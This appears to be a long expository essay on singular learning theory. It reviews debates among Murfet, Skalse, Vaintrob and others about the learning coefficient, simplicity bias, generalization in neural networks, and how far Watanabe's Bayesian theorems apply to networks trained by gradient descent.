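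This model's parameter-function map has the same bias. If u is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the coefficient of x⁴ has a 5% chance of being within 0.001 of 1, but only about a 0.017% chance of being within 0.001 of zero. A function with a low λ therefore need not be simple in any ordinary sense.

Murfet accepted this in his reply to Skalse. He explained that Kolmogorov complexity measures how many bits it takes to specify a program from scratch, while λ measures how many more it takes to make an almost correct parameter a little more accurate. In the model above, halving a small tolerance on the loss takes 1/6 of a bit near x⁴ and 1/2 of a bit near the zero function. Murfet thought the two kinds of complexity were related but not the same, and agreed that someone could design a learner in which they conflict.

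Carroll called the polynomial example pathological. He expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably well correlated in practice, as in his experiment, where the posterior came to put more probability on one-neuron solutions than on two-neuron ones. Skalse agreed that the example was artificial and that in neural networks a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity. They disagreed about whether singular learning theory explains why.

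### Two questions about generalization

Murfet thought that people discussing the puzzle of generalization were asking two questions at once. The first is how a model with far too many parameters can generalize at all, given that the classical version of Occam's razor penalizes every parameter. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, do generalize well.

Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering question (i), since Watanabe's formula penalizes λ instead of the number of parameters. His remaining doubts were about the theory's assumptions, including its treatment of training as Bayesian learning. Skalse had never found question (i) very mysterious, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some probability to every computable model, so he saw no special importance in the number of parameters.

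Murfet said the theory was far from answering question (ii). An answer would have to include something specific to neural networks, and the theory had only a few such results on generalization. These covered networks with the smooth activation function tanh, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks. For deep linear networks, Miki Aoyagi had found that λ stays below a fixed limit however many layers the network has. Nobody could say what sets neural networks apart from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

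He did think that the theory turned question (ii) into a more precise one. Instead of averaging over the whole posterior, suppose that a learner draws one parameter from it at random and predicts with that. This is closer to using a single trained network. Its expected loss on new data is what Watanabe calls the Gibbs generalization error:

G ≈ L0 + (λ + ν)/n

Here L0 is roughly the loss of the best solution, and ν is the singular fluctuation, which reflects how the losses on different examples vary together. In a regular model that can express the truth, λ and ν are both half the number of parameters, so predicting with one drawn parameter gives twice the excess error of the averaged prediction. In a singular model both can be much smaller. Question (ii) then becomes why L0, λ and ν are all low when neural networks learn from natural data. Murfet said he didn't know much about the answer.

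Skalse accepted that this was a relevant and nontrivial step, but still thought studying the parameter-function map would lead to an answer sooner. He agreed with how Murfet described the criticism in question (ii), writing "I could not have described it better myself", and added a note to the original post directing readers to Murfet's comment.

Murfet defended Hoogland's and Carroll's posts as correct in context, but conceded that some readers thought the posts answered question (ii). He offered to discuss adding an explanation of the two questions. He thought the theory was then useful for understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in training, and might later help explain generalization. Skalse also expected the theory to help with phase transitions.

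The stronger claim has continued to appear since this exchange. FAR.AI, which hosts Hoogland's 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, summarizes it with the statement that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize through degeneracy in loss landscapes".

### Does the theory ignore the parameter-function map?

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, challenged Skalse's third premise in a comment posted on his behalf. The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions. Forré was puzzled that Skalse accused the theory of ignoring the map and then tried to refute it with an example in which an unusual map changes the coefficient. He considered λ/n a satisfying result about generalization. Like the VC dimension, it relates error to a measure of complexity, but it describes the average case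 rather than the worst case and accounts for the task. He suggested that Skalse's real complaint was that deep learning researchers want to know things the theory does not yet cover.

Forré was right that the third premise is false as Skalse worded it, but a weaker premise would have been enough for much of Skalse's purpose. The general theorems take the map as given and don't identify which maps produce a low λ on real tasks. To find out, researchers have to calculate or measure λ for particular networks, and almost all the exact results concern very simple ones. Another commenter noticed that Skalse's own explanation was close to the definition of λ, since both depend on how much of the parameter space at least approximately computes a given function.

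Hoogland suggested how low λ and simplicity might be connected in neural networks. He thought the polynomial example was misleading because its symmetries are the same everywhere. One can always double θ2 and halve θ3, for instance. Neural networks also have degeneracies that exist only at particular parameter settings. The graph of a ReLU network with one input and one output, for example, is made of straight segments joined at kinks. If two neighboring segments line up, the kink between them disappears from the graph. Its position can then shift along the line without changing the function, at least until it meets another kink.

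This gives at least a partial reason to expect simple functions to have low coefficients. The data constrain both the position of a visible kink and its change of slope, so it typically contributes 1 to λ. A hidden kink's change of slope must be zero, but its position is free, so it contributes only about 1/2. A graph with fewer visible kinks therefore has a lower λ. Hoogland expected something similar for the building blocks of algorithms, such as loops and conditional statements, but had no proof.

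He was wrong to say that the polynomial's symmetries are the same everywhere. When θ2θ3 has to equal zero, the solutions form a cross instead of a smooth curve, and the center of the cross is the kind of local degeneracy he described. In that model, though, such degeneracies change only the multiplicity.

Hoogland also compared the choice of architecture to the choice of programming language in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, where changing the language changes program lengths by only a limited amount. He conjectured that a function's complexity similarly varies by only a limited amount between architectures, so most details of the parameter-function map would not matter. Skalse replied that the conjecture might be trivially true, since λ has a highest and a lowest value in each model anyway. Skalse also thought the details did matter, because different architectures generalize in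 noticeably different ways and might even differ in how likely a model is to pursue goals of its own.

Filan argued that a neural network learns simple data more easily, if "simple" means that a small network can produce it. Suppose that a network with three hidden neurons generates the data and a network with four learns it. The learner has a spare neuron. If this fourth neuron has the same incoming weights as the third and an outgoing weight of zero, the network can gradually transfer the third neuron's outgoing weight to the fourth without changing its output. If the fourth neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero instead, either set can change while the other stays at zero. If the data had come from a network with four neurons, the learner would need all of its own and would have none of this freedom. Its λ is therefore lower when a smaller network generated the data, and a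 lower λ makes the data easier to learn.

Filan thought this argument was closer to a proof in Watanabe's setting than in Skalse's. Skalse thought it could probably become a proof in either setting, under assumptions such as Bayesian learning and data generated by a small network. Watanabe's bound for ReLU networks is consistent with both the argument and Carroll's experiment.

Skalse also asked whether Filan was just assuming that networks tend to learn functions that match what people already believe about the world. Filan denied this and said the argument assumed only that small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. Skalse thought the two assumptions were equivalent if networks tend to learn functions that small networks can compute. Filan's argument gives a reason for that tendency, which Skalse's account lacked, but it also depends on an assumption about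 the world.

### What later research has added

By 2026 the two accounts had moved closer together. Zach Furman, who worked on the learning coefficient with Edmund Lau, argued in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) that training a network is something like an efficient search for a program, and discussed singular learning theory as a way to make this idea precise. In a comment, Furman agreed that the parameter-function map strongly favors simple functions, "basically for SLT reasons", but warned that this claim easily becomes tautological. If "simple" means only that a function occupies a lot of parameter space, networks favor simple functions by definition.

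One way to avoid the tautology is to measure simplicity separately from parameter space. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* for networks that classify Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are zeros and ones. They varied the network's bias toward some functions over others by moving the network between an ordered and a chaotic regime. By combining this bias with an estimate of how well different kinds of functions fit the data, they accurately predicted which functions networks trained by stochastic gradient descent would learn.

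They found that the preference for simple functions exactly offsets the increase in the number of functions as complexity grows. In the small example above, each 30-bit function had about a millionth of the weight of a 10-bit one, but there were about a million times as many of them. A network with this preference gives similar total weight to each level of complexity, so structure in the data determines which level it learns. This is strong evidence for the rival account in a small setting, and it predicts what trained networks do. It doesn't explain why the architecture has this preference or show whether the same is true of large language models.

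Other researchers have tested different measures of simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, described learning in terms of the same kind of two-part message that Urdshals and colleagues had used. In tests on partly synthetic data, as the amount of data grew, networks switched from one feature to another in the same order as an ideal compressor would. More data can therefore lead a network to give up a crude shortcut, but also to adopt a complicated cue that is unreliable in new conditions.

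*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes fitting a polynomial to what a network computes and measuring complexity by the polynomial's effective degree. This degree predicted generalization better than the sharpness of the loss did, and penalizing high degree during training improved results on images, text and reinforcement learning. Such results show that a preference for simplicity is useful on many tasks, which matters for question (ii), but the paper doesn't derive that preference from the network's architecture.

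Sterkenburg and colleagues identify a more general gap in explanations of this kind. Classical theorems connect a small class of functions to good generalization, whatever the individual functions are like. Newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the one function the learner chooses, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this to good generalization. They add that this simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. The curves sin(αx), for example, have only one parameter, but they can separate any number of suitably chosen points in every possible way. In their view, calling a preference "Occam's razor" can hide a substantial assumption about which functions are likely to be true.

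This criticism applies directly to the account based on the parameter-function map, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss through Mingard's work. It applies differently to singular learning theory, where the missing link is between λ and real tasks. Watanabe proved a connection between λ and the error of a Bayesian learner, but λ isn't simplicity in the ordinary sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simplicity. The world itself may be simple, although they find this too sweeping to explain much. People may collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Or the preference may be justified only for particular kinds of task, which researchers would then have to study one at a time.

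Lucius Bushnaq of the interpretability company Goodfire approached question (ii) by comparing networks with programs. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) proved a bound for Bayesian learning on networks that doesn't assume unlimited data or that all the examples come from the same distribution. Suppose some setting of the weights predicts well, and a fraction v of the parameter space gives nearly the same predictions on every possible input. Over n examples, the learner's total error in bits is then at most that setting's total error, plus log2(1/v), plus n times a small tolerance. If v is about one in a million, the second term is about 20 bits, however many examples there are.

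The bound is useful when some good solution fills a large enough part of the parameter space, so question (ii) becomes why a good solution would fill that much of it. For an ideal learner that searches over programs, short programs automatically get a large share of the space, because there are many ways to add meaningless bits to the end of a short program. Bushnaq conjectured that this might also be true of some networks but doubted that it is true of every architecture, and gave polynomials as a likely exception.

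Bushnaq tried to prove the conjecture for transformers that reason in many steps, but could not. A network that needs only some of its neurons has to stop the others from interfering. It can do this by giving them very negative biases, after which their other weights can take almost any value. But this constrains the biases, so a short program gets a smaller share of the parameter space than the proof requires. He did not know what further property an architecture would need.

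A reader raised the question again in 2026, asking under the forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* whether singular learning theory had already explained why large networks generalize. Murfet said it had not. The theory provides a framework in which Bayesian learning with very large models need not generalize poorly, and he thought that knowing this earlier would have saved theorists years of confusion. But showing that generalization is possible doesn't explain why it happens, and networks do not learn by Bayesian updating. Murfet expected the gap between Bayesian learning and actual training to turn out smaller than it looked, because he thought the posterior would predict fairly well where stochastic gradient descent ends up.

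## Do theorems about idealized Bayesian learners apply to trained networks?

Watanabe's theorems differ from practice in three ways. They concern Bayesian learning rather than ordinary training, they describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, and they require the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, which it is not in ReLU networks. Forré thought Skalse should have opened with differences of this kind, perhaps in a table comparing what people want from a theory with what this one currently provides.

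### Unlimited data

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse argued that learning theorists already understand generalization with unlimited data, so new theorems about that limit add little. Skalse's main example was the agnostic PAC (probably approximately correct) theorem, which covers yes-or-no classification by any learner that picks the function with the fewest mistakes on its training data.

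If a model's VC dimension is finite, then for any chosen margin, such as one percentage point, and confidence level, such as 99%, there is a number of examples that is enough for every data distribution. With that many examples, the learner's true error rate will, with at least the chosen confidence, exceed that of the best function the model can express by no more than the margin. This guarantee is called "agnostic" because the model need not contain the true function.

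The number of training examples required can be enormous, because it is proportional to the VC dimension and inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error. With a VC dimension of 500,000 and a margin of one percentage point, it is around 5 billion, ignoring constant factors and the extra examples needed for higher confidence. Skalse's example of the generalization puzzle had 50,000 images. A reader therefore objected to the claim that classical theory is "fully adequate". Skalse answered that the phrase applied only when there are enough data to outweigh the learner's preferences among functions, and agreed that classical theory does not explain what happens with less data.

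Skalse expected theorems about the infinite-data limit to be weaker versions of general results like the PAC theorem. But the PAC theorem is a worst-case guarantee, whereas Watanabe's formula for excess loss, λ/n, depends on the task. If λ were 50, a Bayesian learner would need about 5,000 examples to reduce its excess loss to 0.01. Excess loss is not an error rate, so one can't directly compare the 5,000 with the 5 billion. The main difficulty is that Watanabe proved the formula only for the limit, and his proof does not show that it is accurate at 5,000 examples.

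Murfet replied that how widely an asymptotic formula applies is an empirical question. The formula had worked surprisingly well with a few hundred examples in the toy model of superposition, but he did not know whether it would be useful for language models and their datasets. He called this one of his main doubts about the theory. He also told AXRP that one term the formula omits, which depends on the prior weight of a region, was large enough to matter in the toy model at the sample sizes his group used.

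Dmitry Vaintrob, a coauthor of the modular addition study, was at first less worried. He commented under Skalse's post that realistic networks probably see enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. He later argued against relying on the limit in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that Watanabe's formula is right for any fixed network given enough data, but thinks that real networks never see that much.

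Vaintrob's first reason is the number of weights. Watanabe holds it fixed while the amount of data grows, but modern networks have a huge number of them. In the worst case, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula holds grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. Vaintrob conceded that such worst cases often don't arise in practice, so the argument isn't strong by itself.

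His second reason is that a singularity has to be exact. Suppose the excess loss is w⁴ + 0.000001w². Because of the tiny second term, λ is 1/2, as in any regular model with one parameter. But that term matters only when w is below about 0.001, where the excess loss is around one part in a trillion. With fewer than about a trillion examples, the learner behaves as if λ were 1/4, so the approximate singularity describes it well and the exact coefficient, though correct, is useless. Almost any small mismatch between a network and its task can add such a term.

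This example suits the theory because the large term and the small one differ so much in size that the small one can be ignored. Vaintrob doubts that real networks have such a clean separation. He considered a weight matrix that engineers replace with the product of two smaller ones, a common way to save memory. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of several perpendicular directions. Singular learning theory makes an interesting prediction when some of these values are exactly zero. In trained networks they instead tend to shrink gradually, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

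If α is 0.4, the 500th value is about 8% of the first, and the 501st is 0.08% smaller than the 500th. Treating the small values as zero therefore requires a cutoff between two nearly equal numbers. Vaintrob compared predictions based on such cutoffs with an exact formula for Bayesian learning, and reported that the predictions got even the general form of the free energy wrong. He left out most of the calculation and acknowledged that factoring a matrix may be a poor model of how networks learn.

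He also cited a calculation for modular addition that uses mean field theory, a method from physics for systems with many interacting parts. To a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights behave like a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the free energy depends on an integral over that distribution. The resulting coefficient isn't the learning coefficient λ of any singularity, because λ must be a rational number and this coefficient need not be.

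In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob chose a task where Watanabe's assumptions hold exactly. The network has one input, 128 neurons with the smooth activation function tanh, and 256 weights. The correct output is always zero. Any function this network computes can be written as a sum of increasingly rapidly oscillating components, called Hermite polynomials. The higher components are so small that they hardly affect the loss. A Bayesian learner with a realistic amount of data can't detect them, so it leaves them unconstrained.

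Each component that the data constrain adds at most 1/2 to the estimated λ, so the estimate starts low and rises slowly as more components become detectable. In Vaintrob's sampling experiment, it grew roughly as the square of log n. He calculated that it would need an astronomical amount of data to reach its theoretical value, which he gave as 64. Until then, the network would generalize better than the theoretical value implies.

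Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at Melbourne, pointed out that the true coefficient is much lower than 64, and Watanabe emailed Vaintrob the same correction. A lower coefficient greatly reduces the number of examples required. If the estimate grows as the square of log n, it needs only half the log n to reach a value a quarter as high, so a requirement of 10^80 examples would fall to 10^40. In the comments on *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob accepted the correction but said the basic problem remained.

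Gerraty found this plausible for that network but disputed Vaintrob's claim that it happens with any analytic activation function. He described a two-layer linear network whose λ does not depend on its width, so widening it need not make the limit harder to reach. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks behave differently.

Vaintrob had already allowed two exceptions, one for very symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic models and one for models with only about 20 parameters. The best evidence that Watanabe's formula works with little data comes from the toy model of superposition, which has 18 parameters, so Vaintrob also expects the formula to work there. We can infer little from this evidence about a network with billions of weights.

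### Gradient descent instead of a posterior

Skalse rejected the objection that networks do not learn by Bayesian updating. Experiments had shown that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) tends to find the same functions that Bayesian sampling favors. Skalse also observed that the optimizer matters less than the architecture, which also weakens the objection.

Murfet told Skalse that he probably saw the gap between Bayesian learning and network training as bigger than Skalse did. He said on the AXRP podcast that comparing them is most useful when two solutions are close together, so that training could move toward either one next. One step might lower the loss more, while the other leads to a simpler solution. Researchers can work out which solution has the higher posterior probability and check whether SGD moves toward it. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole path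 of training and is much harder to predict from the posterior.

Another difference is that training has a starting point and a Bayesian posterior does not. Filan pointed out that deep linear networks learn in distinct steps if their weights start very close to zero, but barely need to move if the weights start larger. Murfet had not studied the question, but guessed that different priors might reproduce the effect through terms that the free energy formula leaves out.

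Vaintrob thought people greatly underestimated the gap between SGD and sampling. He argued that nobody could explain why networks sometimes memorize modular addition, even though they can learn the rule, without recognizing that the two processes are very different. Another commenter replied that a posterior also gives memorizing solutions some weight, so they should appear occasionally, and asked whether they appeared more often than predicted.

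A rough calculation suggests that trained networks can depart from the Bayesian posterior. Lakkapragada's networks each trained on 40% of the possible sums modulo 53, or about 1,120 examples. If a memorizing solution fits these as well as the rule does but has a λ higher by just 10, the posterior odds in favor of the rule are about 10^30 to 1, ignoring smaller terms. Yet only 168 of the 500 networks had grokked by the end of training. Some of the others might have done so later, but when training ended they were not behaving like samples from the posterior.

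Random noise connects Bayesian learners and trained networks mathematically. The sampler that Lau and colleagues used adds noise to gradient descent so that, over time, it approximates a Bayesian posterior at a chosen temperature. SGD is already noisy because each small batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* lists conditions under which SGD approximates this sampler. The steps must be small, each batch must be much smaller than the dataset, and the noise must change only slowly as the weights change. The temperature rises with the learning rate and falls as the batches get larger.

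The condition on the noise can fail at the solutions that matter. If a network trained with squared error fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stops.

Gradient descent can miss the most degenerate point, as it can on the cross from the first section. If the excess loss is w1²w2², weights that start at w1 = 0.8 and w2 = 0.5 and follow the gradient downhill in tiny steps without noise keep w1² − w2² constant. They end at about (0.62, 0), on one arm of the cross, and stay there. The center is more degenerate, but only weights that start with equal magnitudes reach it. With a little noise at every step, the weights would move along both arms and eventually reach the center.

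*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) states the general point in terms of the order of two limits. Taking the noise to zero and then the training time to infinity can give a different result from taking the limits in the opposite order. Noiseless training corresponds to the first case, and Watanabe's posterior to the second.

An earlier proof linking SGD to the posterior assumed that the loss is quadratic around its minima, as in a regular model. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) tried to extend this link to singular models. They compared the weights late in training to a fluid seeping through porous rock. A particle in ordinary random motion takes four times as long to travel twice as far. Weights late in training often take longer than that, and might take sixteen times as long.

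Hennick and De Baerdemacker connected this slowdown to the local learning coefficient and to how much of the nearby low-loss space SGD can reach in a given time. From these they derived a local steady state that resembles the posterior but is more heavily concentrated in the areas SGD can reach. They reported experimental support for this on several models and datasets.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker's result partly explains why Skalse's evidence and Vaintrob's can both be right, since SGD may follow the posterior within a region and still fail to cross to a better one. But the derivation assumes large batches, a late stage of training, and a learning coefficient that is roughly constant nearby. They expect the last assumption to hold away from phase transitions. The developmental interpretability agenda depends on what happens during those transitions, where the result is least useful.

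The resemblance is also hard to test directly in a large network, because nobody can sample the network's posterior accurately. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) explains that with a fixed step size, the usual sampler settles on a distribution that differs from the true posterior. Steadily shrinking the steps removes this error in theory, but *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the proofs rest on assumptions that neural networks typically don't meet.

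### Losses with sharp corners

Skalse's remaining objection was to the idea that a learner ends up near the most singular points, where several valleys of low loss cross. If this were generally true, researchers might be able to understand a network by studying a limited number of these points. Skalse thought it required both an analytic loss and unlimited data.

Skalse gave an example of a loss landscape with two weights and two valleys that cross at the origin. A point that moves at random through this landscape comes near the crossing more often than it comes near any other single low-loss point, but it spends most of its time elsewhere in the valleys.

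The function min(|w1|, |w2|) has valleys like this. It is zero along both axes, and its walls stay equally steep up to the crossing. The function w1²w2² has the same two valleys, but its walls flatten toward the center, so more of the settings near the center have a low loss. The table covers settings with both weights between −1 and 1. It shows what share of those with an excess loss below 1/n lie in the central square where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1.

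| Examples n | Sharp valleys | w1²w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 10% | 18% |
| 10^8 | 10% | 55% |
| 10^12 | 10% | 69% |
| 10^39 | 10% | 90% |

Skalse was right that the result can fail when the loss is not analytic, because with sharp valleys, more data never increase the share of posterior probability near the point where the valleys cross. With the loss w1²w2², most of the posterior probability does eventually lie near the crossing, but only with an unrealistically large amount of data.

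The crossing does not have a lower λ in either case. With sharp valleys, λ and the multiplicity are both 1 at every point of the valleys, including the crossing. With w1²w2², only the multiplicity differs at the crossing, and it affects the posterior only through powers of log n, which grow very slowly.

A Bayesian learner favors some other crossings more strongly. The loss w1²w2²(w1 − w2)² has three valleys that meet at the origin. Its λ is 1/3 there and 1/2 elsewhere in the valleys, so the odds in favor of the crossing grow as n^(1/6), or about tenfold by a million examples. Whether a learner concentrates at a crossing therefore depends on how flat the loss becomes there, which a plot of the valleys alone doesn't show.

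ReLU has a kink, but ReLU neurons do not necessarily produce sharp valleys. For example, the one-neuron ReLU network whose correct output is zero gives the smooth cross. Carroll's experiments also used ReLU networks, and the posterior still moved to the simpler solution. In these small cases at least, the theory was a good guide even though the activation function was not analytic.

Kosoy had disagreed with Hoogland's view that the issue was unimportant, partly because she expected λ to be harder to calculate for smooth activation functions. Skalse was closer to Hoogland on the narrow question, since a smooth function can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes. But with unlimited data a learner would eventually detect even a tiny difference between the two functions, so Skalse worried more about the two assumptions together than about either one alone.

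The higher components in Vaintrob's tanh network are so faint because tanh is smooth. With ReLU they fade more slowly, so the learner would need less data to detect them, but he expects ReLU to weaken the singular structure as well. Researchers who choose a smooth activation function to satisfy Watanabe's theorems may therefore need far more data before those theorems describe the network accurately.

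### Which uses depend on the theorems?

Predicting a trained network's error from λ/n requires closing all three gaps, or at least having evidence that they are small for that network. So does calculating how many examples it takes to move a network away from a misaligned shortcut, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues did for an ideal Bayesian learner.

Researchers who use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to decide when to look inside a network need much less than a proof that SGD behaves like the Bayesian posterior, because the rise in loss that the LLC reflects is meaningful however the network was trained. Murfet made this argument on the AXRP podcast and predicted that if the LLC kept matching structures that researchers had found by other means, the question of whether such a proof exists would come to seem "a little bit academic".

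Vaintrob mostly agrees about the measurement but would rather call the estimate a heat capacity, a term from physics that does not imply a singularity. He praises the studies of modular addition and attention heads on that basis, and notes that none of them requires Watanabe's limit to hold. He also expects singularities to matter in small parts of a network, such as the few components that carry out modular addition, once researchers have accounted for the larger effects of having so many weights.

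The sampler is the weak point of the measurement. Murfet doubts that anyone will ever model a large network's posterior accurately, but thinks the LLC may depend on a signal strong enough for a crude sampler to detect. He trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute size. But even a change could be misleading if the sampler's error differs between the two stages of training being compared.

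Researchers can catch such mistakes by examining the trained network, as Wang and colleagues did by disabling attention heads, but they can't do this before training. Developers who want to choose training data in advance and rely on the result would need either trial runs that resemble the final one or a theory that covers SGD with finite data.
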